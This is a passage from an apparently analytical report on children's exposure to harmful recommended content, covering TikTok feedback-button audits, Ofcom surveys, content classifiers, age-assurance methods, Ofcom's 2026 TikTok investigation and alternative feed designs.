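| Kept watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skipped videos within two seconds | 16% |
| Pressed "not interested" on cooking videos | 4.75% |

In the study, the accounts that pressed "not interested" watched each video on the topic first. Their watch time therefore suggested interest while the button signalled the opposite, and the button had the greater effect on recommendations. This is encouraging for teenagers who can't look away from a distressing video but do press the button afterwards. It took only about ten presses (4.75% of 200 videos).

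The 4.75% was not significantly different from what new accounts with no interest in cooking received, so the button had in effect returned the feed to normal. It could not be expected to do much better. For harmful content, the normal level depends on what the platform allows into everyone's feed.

The researchers then ran a longer experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of the 15 runs, pressing "not interested" reduced how much of the topic appeared significantly more than skipping did. The other five showed no clear difference. For the next 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic while matching accounts kept rejecting them. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the accounts that went back to watching received significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping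 and in five of the 15 after pressing "not interested".

A relapse isn't always a fault, since people do go back to things like cooking videos. But it means one bad evening can undo a deliberate decision by someone trying to give up gambling.

The accounts pressed "not interested" much more persistently than people do. They pressed it on every video they recognised as on the topic, which came to nearly 5% of everything they saw in the cooking test. Chen and colleagues estimate that real users press it in roughly 0.3% of interactions. The accounts also never developed a new interest to replace the old one, though doing so might have helped. Nor did they have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. The researchers do not claim that real users would get the same results, and they note that a statistically significant change can still fall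 short of what a user hoped for.

Audits of this kind also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits after three years, which took about nine person-months. The results had changed significantly. Watching was now the strongest signal, and its effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. The researchers also obtained their accounts' data under European privacy law and found that TikTok may have ignored some of the likes and follows. If TikTok discounts deliberate actions by accounts that look automated, audits that use test accounts could underestimate the effect of those actions for real users.

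### Newer controls

An earlier review by Smith, Bullen and Huerta pointed out that YouTube's buttons are reactive, because a user has to receive an unwanted video before rejecting it. Newer controls, such as Instagram's list of removable interests and feeds that accept requests in ordinary language, partly solve this problem, since a teenager could in principle use them to rule out a subject before it appeared.

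The teams that built the controls ran both Meta's experiment and the *Shape Your Feed* test. Both compared an improved system with an existing one, so they don't show how much unwanted material a user still receives after setting a preference. Researchers could measure this with the copying method from the TikTok audit. They would give two accounts the same history, remove an interest from one, and count how often that subject appeared in each feed over the next month. Both accounts should also linger on the subject when it appears, since that is when a child would most need the preference to keep working.

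### What children do when they see something harmful

In Ofcom's late-2025 survey, 852 children said where they had come across a harmful item. Ofcom also asked them how they had reacted to it, and some had reacted in more than one way.

| Reaction | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Ignored it or scrolled past | 47% |
| Told an adult | 15% |
| Pressed "not interested", "hide" or a similar control | 15% |
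| Reported it to the service | 12% |
| Blocked someone | 11% |

Children's use of "not interested" and "hide" had not changed since the spring, before the legal duties to protect children took effect. The share who told an adult had risen from 10% to 15%, and from 9% to 21% among 11- and 12-year-olds.

Scrolling past, the most common reaction, roughly halved the amount of unwanted material in the TikTok audit's cooking test, but the test accounts moved on within two seconds. A boy who watches a car crash video for fifteen seconds before scrolling past would tell Ofcom that he ignored it, while TikTok would have recorded fifteen seconds of watching.

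Children use the buttons more than the 15% figure suggests. When Ofcom asked a separate group of 1,735 children aged 8 to 17 about the previous four weeks, half said they had used such a control to reduce unwanted content on at least one service. "Not interested" was the most popular, at 35%. The two results are compatible because the second question covered everything a child saw in those four weeks, not just harmful content. A child who rejected one advertisement but scrolled past many harmful posts would still count as having used a control. The 15% also includes children who saw the harmful item in a comment, a game or a group chat, where there may have been no such button.

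The share of 8- to 12-year-olds who used "not interested" rose from 31% to 37% between the two waves, and the share who used "hide" rose from 16% to 21%. Perhaps these children had learned about the buttons or found them easier to use. They may also have had more to reject, which would not be good news. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, however, the share who used "dislike" fell from 27% to 20%.

Two 12-year-olds on Ofcom's small Children's Online Insight Panel said that the "not interested" button had improved their TikTok feeds. One of them said that after she pressed it the videos "go away so that you aren't seeing as many sad videos". Two children are too few to establish how well the button works, but their experience is consistent with the audit.

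A 15-year-old boy on the panel, by contrast, had come across so many copies of a violent video that blocking one account didn't help, and he felt he could only scroll past.

Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025) notes that blocking and reporting tools are widely available but that children often do not use them. In Ofcom's survey, 87% of 11- to 17-year-olds had heard of reporting tools, but among those who had not reported a harmful item, the most common reason was not knowing how (27%). Ofcom asked only the 119 children who had managed to report something whether the tools were easy to use, and 86% said they were. Of the same group, 27% said that the service had removed the content. A 14-year-old on the panel described a friend who reported something on TikTok, saw the same content again days later, and concluded that there was no point.

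### A rough estimate of the combined effect

Multiplying the share of children who use a control by the share of similar recommendations it prevents gives a rough estimate of its average effect. If 15% of children reject a harmful item and a rejection prevents 11% of similar recommendations, the average reduction across all the children is about 2% (0.15 × 0.11). With Mozilla's figure of 43% for "don't recommend channel", the reduction is about 6% (0.15 × 0.43).

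This is only an illustration. It combines data on British children using many services in 2025 with data on YouTube volunteers in 2021 and 2022, and the 43% figure is for a different button from the ones Ofcom asked about. It also assumes that children who press the buttons see as much harmful content as those who don't, and it leaves out the effect of skipping.

More generous assumptions give a much larger reduction. If every press of "not interested" or "hide" came from the 35% of children who had met the harmful item in their feed, then three in seven of those children pressed. With Liu and colleagues' 88%, the reduction for these children would be about 38%, but this assumes that they press as persistently as a test account does.

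The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements than for predicting results. If every child pressed a button that prevents 11% of similar recommendations, those recommendations would fall by 11%. If only 15% of children pressed a button that prevents 88%, they would fall by 13%. Making a weak button work properly would therefore achieve more than a campaign to teach children about it, even if the campaign reached every child.

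Making a button easier to find is still worthwhile because it costs platforms little. Mozilla found that, excluding the most prolific users, participants with its one-click button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, while those with only YouTube's own controls, which take at least two clicks, gave it 23 times. The extra button did not reduce how much people watched, so a platform would have little commercial reason to resist it. However, the participants were volunteers who cared about the subject, and children might respond less. Even if the share of children pressing the button doubled to 30%, the two estimates would rise only to about 3% and 13%.

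### Who should do the work

A more basic objection is that these controls make children responsible for protection that the company should provide. Even if a "not interested" button works perfectly, the child has to see the video, recognise that it is bad for them, find the button and press it. They may have to do this again when the subject returns. If the video explains a method of suicide, the harm may be done before the child first presses the button.

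The children who use these controls may also not be the ones who receive the most harmful material. Ofcom's figures do not show whether they are, and there are reasons to expect that they aren't. A teenager who is drawn to videos about self-harm has no wish to reject them, and another may be too upset to think of using a button. One 17-year-old on Ofcom's panel was shocked to see footage of a fatal shooting in his TikTok feed, but said he hadn't thought to report it and wasn't sure why. If a company pointed to its reporting tool as his protection, it would be relying on him to be calm just after he had seen the footage.

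But children know things about themselves that no classifier can learn from a video. The 12-year-old girl who praised "not interested" said that some of the sad videos were relatable, because she doesn't like school, while others were too sad. A moderator might see no difference between them. In an earlier Mozilla study, a participant who was coming out as transgender received many videos that described their transition as mental illness. Many viewers might regard such videos as ordinary political argument, and a platform that removed them for everyone would face a serious complaint about free expression. A button lets one person avoid these videos while leaving them available to others.

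Asking people what they want also has some merit. Becca Ricks, who co-wrote Mozilla's audit, argued in Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* that inferring preferences by watching people is "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate". Her argument is harder to apply to a 12-year-old, since some paternalism towards children is appropriate. But a platform that ignores a child's stated refusal and relies on their watch time instead is overruling the child in favour of more viewing, which isn't protective.

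I think both sides are right about different content. The burden-shifting objection is decisive for material that would be dangerous to almost any child, but weak for material that troubles one child and comforts another. A practical test is whether the platform keeps the worst content out of the feed of a child who never presses a feedback button. If it does, the button is a useful addition, but if it doesn't, the company is using the button as a substitute for protection it should have provided.

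When some children press "not interested", this could also help children who never use the button. If hundreds of 13-year-olds reject the same video, the platform has a good reason to ask a trained reviewer to look at it, even if it breaks no rule. The reviewer should decide what to do, because an automatic penalty would let an organised group bury videos by gay teenagers, or by people describing their recovery from an eating disorder, by pressing "not interested" often enough.

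## Filtering by content and by age

A filter can protect a child who never presses a feedback button, including one who wants to see harmful content. To do this, the platform must recognise the content without the child's help and know, or guess, that the account belongs to a child. Software makes mistakes at both tasks.

### How software classifies a video

A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post is to belong to a category, such as content that promotes self-harm. A short video gives it several kinds of evidence:

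- **Pictures.** The software samples frames from the video, and a neural network looks for things like wounds or very thin bodies.
- **Sound.** Speech recognition turns the words into text, and a separate program recognises songs and clips that people reuse.
- **Text.** This includes the caption, the hashtags and any writing on the screen.

It helps to assess a video's images, sound and caption together. A girl looking in a mirror is harmless, and so is a sad song, but combined with a caption about her lowest weight, they may promote an eating disorder. The classifier that Xue and colleagues used in their TikTok audit worked only from written descriptions of the videos, and it seems to have missed many that human reviewers judged harmful.

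Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so they also learn the labellers' inconsistencies. If reviewers can't agree on whether a gloomy poem promotes hopelessness, the software has no correct answer to learn.

Exact copies are easier to filter, because a platform can compute a digital fingerprint of a known video and block every upload that matches it. Ofcom says its enforcement work got risky file-sharing services to do this for child abuse material. The same method could have helped the 15-year-old on Ofcom's panel who kept seeing copies of one violent video, but it can't detect new videos.

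### How a rare harm produces many false alarms

The classifier gives each video a score, and the platform acts on videos above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful videos but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a platform receives a million new videos. Of these, 1,000 promote self-harm, and 5,000 of the harmless ones are about recovery or offer support. All the numbers in the table are invented.

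| Threshold | Harmful videos caught | Harmless videos flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Recovery and support videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 3,000 |
| Medium | 850 | 4,995 | 14.5% | 1,500 |
| High | 700 | 999 | 41% | 500 |

At the low threshold, the classifier catches 95% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones. Those 19,980 harmless videos make up more than 95% of all the videos it flags.

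How many harmless videos a filter can acceptably flag depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 150 more harmful videos but flags 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 27 for each harmful video caught. Lowering it from medium to low flags about 150 more harmless videos for each extra harmful one. That is worthwhile if the harmful videos explain how to kill yourself, because a teenager has plenty of other clips to watch, but not if they only show sad quotations.

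The false alarms fall disproportionately on recovery and support videos, though. People describing how they stopped harming themselves use many of the same words as people encouraging self-harm, so the low threshold in the example removes three-fifths of recovery and support videos but only about 2% of everything else. Teenagers looking for evidence that people get better lose the most. Creators may also switch to code words to avoid the filter, which makes everyone's videos harder to classify.

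Human reviewers can restore some of this material. At half a minute per video, checking every video flagged at the low threshold would take about 174 hours per million uploads, which a large company can afford. Some decisions would still be hard, because some recovery videos include old photographs or past weights that another person with an eating disorder may treat as a target.

### Exclude, rank lower or limit

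Excluding a video from children's feeds is the right response when a single viewing could be dangerous, but a false alarm does more harm under exclusion than under any other response.

A platform that is less sure can lower the video's ranking instead, but this protects children least when they find the content hardest to stop watching. In the earlier example, the dieting video scored 0.84 and the football video 0.60. Multiplying the dieting video's score by 0.7 reduces it to 0.59, which puts the football video first. If the girl then lingers on similar videos and the share of the dieting video she is expected to watch rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its score is 0.99 before the reduction and 0.69 after it, so it ranks first again.

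A limit on how often a theme recurs doesn't have this weakness, because watching more videos can't raise the limit. YouTube uses such limits for teenagers. They suit content that is harmful when seen repeatedly. Occasional false alarms do little harm, because a teenager who sees one wrongly flagged video a day never reaches the limit. A platform can therefore set a lower threshold for counting a video towards the limit than for excluding it altogether.

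The size of the limit matters. Without one, dieting videos in the earlier example made up 57% of the girl's feed after six days, or about 51 of the 90 videos a typical TikTok user watches daily. A limit of two in every 20 would reduce this to nine. But Molly Russell saw between eleven and twelve posts a day about suicide, self-harm and depression, so nine a day is hardly a safe level for material like that.

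Platforms also have to decide what counts as one theme. If dieting, body comparison, loneliness and hopelessness each have a separate limit of 10%, distressing content could fill 40% of a feed without exceeding any limit. A joint limit on all four would prevent this.

### Teenage settings and how well they work

Instagram's "13+" setting filters content across a teenager's whole account. Meta modelled it on film ratings and switches it on by default for under-18s, who need a parent's permission to loosen it. Meta has promised Ofcom that it will extend the setting to British teenagers on Facebook.

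The comparison with films is easy for parents to understand, but it has limits. A film board watches the whole film before rating it, whereas software has to rate most posts on Instagram. A film rating also applies to one film at a time, but a feed with forty posts about feeling ugly would be unsuitable for a 13-year-old even if one such post might be suitable.

Instagram's earlier protections performed poorly in independent testing. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and several child-safety groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). They judged that eight worked, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and how the tools work, and said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content. Many of the 47 tools concerned messages or time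 spent in the app, so the results do not measure content filtering alone.

That test came out shortly before Meta introduced the 13+ setting in October 2025, and the Molly Rose Foundation's audit was earlier still, so neither shows how well the new setting works. Meta's older screening tools missed nearly all the sensitive posts that break no rule, and the new setting has to catch such posts to improve on those tools.

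TikTok defended its record in May 2026 by citing private accounts for teenagers, a ban on direct messages for under-16s and better age assurance, according to The Next Web's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok*. The first two can protect children from strangers but have little to do with what the feed recommends. Ofcom had already legally required Meta, TikTok and YouTube to explain how they detect harmful content and keep it away from children, and was examining their answers.

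Few children report the kind of change that a filter should bring. In a survey of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile, included in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 56% had noticed some change to their online experience since July 2025, but only 16% said they had seen less upsetting or inappropriate material, and 11% said they could no longer use something they had used before. Ofcom points out that children may miss changes that happen out of sight.

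### Why a filter needs to know who is a child

A teenage setting does nothing for a 12-year-old who signed up with a birth date in 1990. This is a common problem: in late 2025, 84% of children aged 8 to 12 told Ofcom that they had used at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat in the past month, although all five have a minimum age of 13. (Some will have used YouTube through a supervised account, which its rules allow.)

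A platform could avoid the problem by filtering everyone's feed, which requires no information about age. This is a reasonable policy for content that encourages suicide, but filtering everything unsuitable for children would also remove war footage, frank discussion of depression and anything the classifier flags by mistake from adults' feeds. Most platforms therefore filter more strictly for children, which requires some form of age assurance.

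The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

### Documents and other records

In the usual document check, software compares a passport or driving licence with a live picture of the person holding it. This establishes the person's exact age, but it also reveals their name and excludes people without the right document.

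Other checks rely on an organisation that has already verified the person. A bank can confirm the age it has on record, and a digital identity service can check a person once and then vouch for them elsewhere. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an Ofcom estimate that about 90% of British 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account.

The British government plans to ban under-16s from major social media platforms from spring 2027. In October, Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considered how platforms could check whether users are 16 or over. Geist's *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* (2026) reports that four methods passed: photo identification, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation. Credit cards, mobile phone records and email-based estimates can show that somebody is an adult but not that they are 16. Ofcom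 also rejected parental consent, citing evidence that some parents give a false age to help their children get round restrictions.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from a picture without trying to identify them. A camera takes the picture, software checks that it shows a live person and not a photograph of one, and a neural network estimates the person's age.

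That number is often wrong by several years. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) summarises tests by NIST, the American standards agency, on about eleven million photographs from sources such as visa applications and police records. Between 2014 and 2024, the average error of the best algorithm on the same set of pictures fell from 4.27 years to 3.08. For people aged 18 to 24, average errors in NIST's first report ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the algorithm and the photographs. Geist puts the error of the best algorithms at nearly two years for teenagers.

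Services can compensate by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit and requiring another check for anyone who appears younger than that. The next table shows the effect for a limit of 16, assuming that the errors average two years, follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

| Challenge age | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who need another check |
|---|---|---|
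| 16 | 35% | 35% |
| 18 | 12% | 66% |
| 19 | 6% | 79% |

With no margin above the age limit, about a third of 15-year-olds get through. With a three-year margin, few do, but most 17-year-olds have to prove their age some other way. According to Geist, Ofcom concluded that the challenge age for a limit of 16 would probably have to be over 18. The second check will often be photo identification, so many teenagers will still need a document even though the method appears not to require one.

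Real errors are also less evenly spread than in this example. In NIST's first report, every algorithm was less accurate for women than for men. With a challenge age of 25, one algorithm wrongly passed 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Rijo also describes a test on a decade of daily self-portraits, in which even the most consistent algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. A child who fails the check one day may therefore pass it the next, unless the service limits attempts.

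A challenge age is an obvious precaution, but when Ofcom examined five social media services, four were using facial estimation without one.

### Inferring age from behaviour

In age inference, a user enters a birth date and a model checks their activity and account details for signs that it is false. The model might flag a user who claims to be 30 but follows mostly school-age accounts and is active mainly outside school hours. Ofcom found four services using such models, and each had built its own. When the result is uncertain, or a user tries to open restricted content or change their stated age, the service may ask for a face scan or a document.

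Age inference requires no action from most users, and it can still detect a child later if they signed up with a false birth date. It also works on the millions of accounts that already exist.

The main drawback of inferring age is that a model needs to observe an account before it can estimate the user's age, so a child may spend days or weeks with an adult's feed. A service can prevent this by treating every new account as a child's until the model classifies it as an adult's, and Ofcom says that services relying on inference must do so, even for users who claim to be over 18. This protects children in the meantime but annoys adults, so a company will be tempted to have the model classify accounts quickly.

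Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out age inference as a way of enforcing the under-16 ban or any other minimum age, because the child has to join and use the service before the model can work. Griffiths (2026), writing to the government for Ofcom in June, had also said that the evidence did not yet show these models to be effective and privacy-preserving enough for the ban.

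Inferring that somebody is an adult can be much simpler, without the platform studying what they watch. The UK Government's *Fact sheet* on the ban says that many adults won't need a new check because their account has been open for more than 16 years, is linked to a credit card or uses an email address whose owner has already proved their age.

### Ofcom's investigation of TikTok

Ofcom's doubts about inference led to a formal case in the summer of 2026. A few months earlier, TikTok had responded to the regulator's demand for safer feeds without making any significant new commitments.

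In July, Ofcom published the results of an indirect test of the four inference models. It asked each service how many users received its protections for children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used the service. Some of the services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates, which suggested that their models might be missing a significant proportion of children.

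Ofcom acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Its estimates included people who watch without logging in, while the services generally counted accounts. Two of the four services said they kept harmful content from all logged-out users, so children in that group may not be exposed to it even if the services fail to identify them.

The method can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose four million children use a service, and the model misses one million of them but mistakes one million adults for children. The service would report four million protected users, the same as the number of children, even though a quarter of the children had no protection. To measure accuracy properly, Ofcom would need a sample of users whose real ages it knew.

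On 16 July, Ofcom opened its investigation into TikTok, citing children's reports of harmful content on the platform and evidence that inference models such as TikTok's may have failed to identify many children (*Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children*, 2026). The case covers both the age checks and the systems meant to keep harmful content away from children.

ChinaTechNews's *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026) reports that TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations and defended its "advanced age inference technologies" as in line with those of its major competitors. Even if that is true, several companies using the same method doesn't make it accurate. Kate Davies, an Ofcom director, replied on BBC Radio that inference "is not in our guidance as an effective method of age check".

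TikTok may have a better legal argument. The law requires services to use highly effective age assurance to keep children from the most serious content, unless they ban that content for everyone. If TikTok's rules ban all of it, the company could argue that this duty doesn't apply. It would still have to show that its systems are designed to stop children encountering the content, and the audits discussed earlier make that harder.

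Opening the case did not mean that Ofcom had found a breach. It expected to spend at least three months gathering and analysing evidence, and promised an update in October. If it finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order other companies to withdraw their services or block access.

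The Next Web suggests that the under-16 ban could make much of the case moot before it ends. That may be right for 13- to 15-year-olds, but the law counts anyone under 18 as a child, so TikTok would still need to tell 16- and 17-year-olds from adults. This is difficult for any method that relies on appearance or behaviour.

In *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), Ofcom tells all social media companies that rely on age inference to switch to a method it recognises or prove that their own is highly effective.

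### The case for watching behaviour

Behavioural data can also reveal that a child's feed has become dangerous. At the low threshold in the earlier table, a single flag is correct less than 5% of the time, so it is weak evidence about the video and even weaker evidence about the viewer. A run of flags is much stronger evidence about both.

In 100 videos from an ordinary feed, that classifier would produce about two flags. In 100 videos from a girl's feed, if a fifth of them promoted self-harm, it would produce about 21 flags, of which 19 would be correct. If errors were independent, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 videos from an ordinary feed would reach ten flags. A platform could therefore step in at ten flags, perhaps by changing the mix of videos or offering a source of help, and rarely be wrong.

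However, errors are not really independent. A boy who follows several recovery accounts might trigger ten false flags in an evening, and he may be just as vulnerable as the girl. Removing the videos that help him would be a bad response, so the platform should check what videos contain before removing them.

The safety argument for using such records is strong because the platform already has them. It would be odd for a company to use a teenager's pauses to choose the next video but ignore that the last thirty videos were about suicide.

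### The data-protection objection

Checking for children means examining every user. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, raised this problem in 2025 in comments on draft EU guidelines. It argued that estimating age is less precise than verifying it and may intrude more on privacy, because it can involve profiling users on a large scale to work out who is likely to be a minor. The European Commission acknowledged in the draft that the EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

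The practice isn't illegal just because it isn't required. The EDPB has also expressed serious doubts about the easier alternative of letting users simply state their age where the risks are high. Its objection to the practice is strongest when a platform would need to collect more data, or keep it longer, to make the model work. Platforms could then use safety to justify keeping data indefinitely.

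Ofcom says that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, allows a service to use profiling to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, if the service can show that this is necessary, proportionate and effective. The service may not use profiling to make up for a weak or missing check.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, and it shows that the two regulators' concerns support each other. Intrusion is justifiable only if it achieves something. If a model misses many children, as Ofcom suspects, the platform has profiled all its users and still left those children unprotected.

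### Collecting less

Some protective designs need very little data. A platform that limits a recurring theme has to know which videos it displayed, but not how long anyone watched them. It could send a phone 30 videos with theme labels and let the phone show 20, skipping any that exceeded the limit. The phone would keep the count and delete it after, say, a week. The company would never need a record that a particular girl had seen a lot of videos about self-harm. However, if the count is deleted every week, the phone can't detect gradual exposure over several months.

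Age checks can also retain less data. Facial age estimation works without storing the picture, and Rijo notes that vendors generally advertise immediate deletion as its advantage over documents. Users have to trust that the picture is deleted unless someone inspects the system. A digital identity service can hold the passport details and share with the platform only that the user is over 16.

A platform that infers users' ages could keep the model's result and delete the analysis behind it. It could also bar its advertising and ranking teams from using the result for anything except protecting children, and skip the analysis for accounts that have already passed a more reliable age check.

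Deleting these records achieves little if the ranking system keeps its own log of everything the child watched. Anyone with access to that log could estimate the child's age or state of mind again. The benefit of a careful safety system therefore depends on how much data the ordinary feed collects.

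## Feeds that do not rely on tracked behaviour

A platform can fill a feed without recording how long a teenager looked at each post. It then needs another way to choose and order posts, and every alternative lets some harmful content through.

| Design | What goes in | Order of items | What a new user sees | How harm can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time order | The accounts the user follows | Newest first | Nothing until they follow somebody | A followed account posts it |
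| Chosen topics | Topics the user ticks | Newest or most popular within each topic | Posts on those topics straight away | A harmful post fits a harmless topic |
| Survey ranking | Answers to questions about posts | Highest predicted answer first | Posts that other people rated well | The user says they want it |
| Editors or popularity | Editors' choices, or everyone's views and likes | Editors' order, or the highest total first | The same as everyone else | One mistake reaches everyone |
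| Current item | The post on the screen | Most similar first | The same as anyone else viewing that post | One harmful post leads to another |
| Reset | Behaviour since the reset | As before the reset | A new account's feed | The feedback loop starts again |

Several of these designs still use other people's behaviour. A popularity chart counts what other people watched and liked, and a system that recommends similar videos may have learned which ones are similar from other people's viewing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, a set of model clauses from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a recommender system as non-personalised if its output for a user does not depend on processing that user's personal data. A popularity chart meets this definition, but a time-ordered feed of followed accounts arguably does not,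 because the list of accounts is also personal data.

### Newest first

In a time-ordered feed, the time a user spends on one post does not affect which posts come next. The girl in the earlier example, who spends twice as long on dieting videos as on others, would see no more of them on the sixth day than on the first, unless she followed more accounts that post them or the ones she already followed posted more often.

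The rule favours people who post constantly. Suppose she follows 50 accounts, of which 49 post once a day and one posts 30 times. That account is 2% of those she follows but supplies 38% of her feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) gives this reward for "spammy" posting as one reason not to make time order compulsory. A fairly easy fix is to limit her feed to three posts a day from any account, which would reduce the prolific account's share to about 6% without the platform needing any information about the girl.

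A harder problem is that people often follow accounts because an algorithm recommended them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the time-ordered one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

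Among people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, 11.7% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed were following conservative accounts at the end of it, compared with 8.0% of those who did not move. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, about 10% followed such accounts whichever feed they used during the experiment.

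The study was about politics, but the same could happen with dieting. A girl who followed twenty dieting accounts because the algorithm suggested them would still see their posts after switching to a chronological feed. A platform that makes the switch for her should also help her review the accounts she follows.

### The 2020 election experiment

The best-known test of time-ordered feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to a time-ordered feed or their usual one for three months. All participants were adults in the United States, and Meta collaborated on the research.

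People with the time-ordered feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the fall at 73%, but this seems to be a misreading of a figure from a companion experiment, in which the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user.

Some of the time went to other apps. According to Iyer, people in the time-ordered group spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok over the whole study (about one and a half minutes a day) and 5.63 more hours on YouTube (about four minutes a day). Both apps rely heavily on recommendations, so a law or policy that changed only one app could move some teenagers to a feed that tracks them just as closely.

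On Facebook, showing posts in time order nearly halved the amount of uncivil content people saw but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also increased political content on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Stop CA's Toxic Feeds Bill*, by the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, opposes a Californian proposal. It cites the rise in untrustworthy content to argue that showing posts in time order could make teenagers' feeds worse. This argument is weaker than it looks, because "untrustworthy" described news sources and the study did not measure posts about self-harm or eating disorders. Uncivil posts, which are probably closer to the bullying and hateful content that British children most often recall, became rarer.

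Facebook is also an awkward place to test time-ordered feeds. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* points out that a time-ordered Facebook feed mixes posts from every page and group a user has joined with comments by every friend, and does not penalise people who post constantly. The lobby group itself quotes an account of leaked Facebook research in which users saw twice as many posts from pages they did not follow, often because friends had commented on them. A feed limited to posts by followed accounts would exclude those posts.

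Time order did better in a later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Northwestern University (2026) reports that William Brady's team compared several feeds there during the eight weeks surrounding the 2024 American election. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content. The time-ordered feed and a feed designed to diversify what people saw showed them less contentious material and still gave them a positive experience. The contrast with the Facebook result suggests that the effect of time order depends heavily on which posts are available to the feed.

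### Topics, charts and the video on the screen

A chronological feed is empty for a 13-year-old who follows nobody. Letting users choose topics from a menu avoids this and gives the platform some control, because it can offer cookery and running but not extreme dieting. The platform still has to label every post, though, and a video that encourages starvation may fit the label "fitness". Users' choices also go out of date, since a child who chooses topics when she joins may never open the menu again.

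Some services let users write the rules for a feed themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes SkyFeed, a tool for building Bluesky feeds from text filters and six kinds of ordering, and Graze Social, which has a public marketplace for user-made feeds. Such feeds are attractive for a teenager with an unusual hobby, but someone could also publish a feed that gathers posts promoting self-harm. A service for children would therefore have to moderate the feeds as well as the posts.

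A popularity chart requires no input from the user, but harmful posts can be very popular, as the Molly Rose Foundation found in its audit of TikTok, so a chart of the most-liked posts might well include some. No company could have people check millions of individual feeds, but editors could check a short chart before any child saw it. At half a minute per post, one person could check a daily list of 1,000 posts in a little over eight hours.

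A single list of 1,000 posts for every 14-year-old in the country will be less relevant to individual users, and will contain little for a girl who plays chess or speaks Welsh at home. Sill, a news aggregator that the Knight-Georgetown Institute also describes, takes a middle course by ranking links by how often people in the user's network share them. That would help the chess player, but it would also show more dieting tips to a girl whose friends share them.

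Recommending from the current item alone allows more variety, and it limits the feedback loop because the system keeps no history. In an invented example, four out of five videos recommended after a dieting video are also about dieting, compared with one in a hundred after any other video. When a user who always watches the next recommendation reaches a dieting video, she will watch five in a row on average. Over a long period, just under 5% of what she watches will be about dieting, whereas the feed that learned from her watch time reached 57% in six days. Five in a row may still be too many for someone with an eating disorder, and the run can be longer if she chooses from a list instead of accepting the next recommendation.

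A recommender system that stores nothing about its users has no record of what they have refused. If a user presses "not interested" on a dieting video, the same video can appear again the next day. The sensible fix is to store only the user's refusals.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Survey ranking still personalises the feed but changes what the ranking optimises for. The platform asks some users whether they want to see posts like the one on the screen, trains a model on their answers, and ranks posts by the answer it predicts each user would give.

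*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested what such a feed might contain. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 adult American users of Twitter, now X. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed, and gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order and without labels showing which feed each came from.

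The table compares the engagement-based feed with time order. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
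| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People therefore wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the newest tweets, and wanted its political choices less. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the engagement-based feed kept people on the platform longer.

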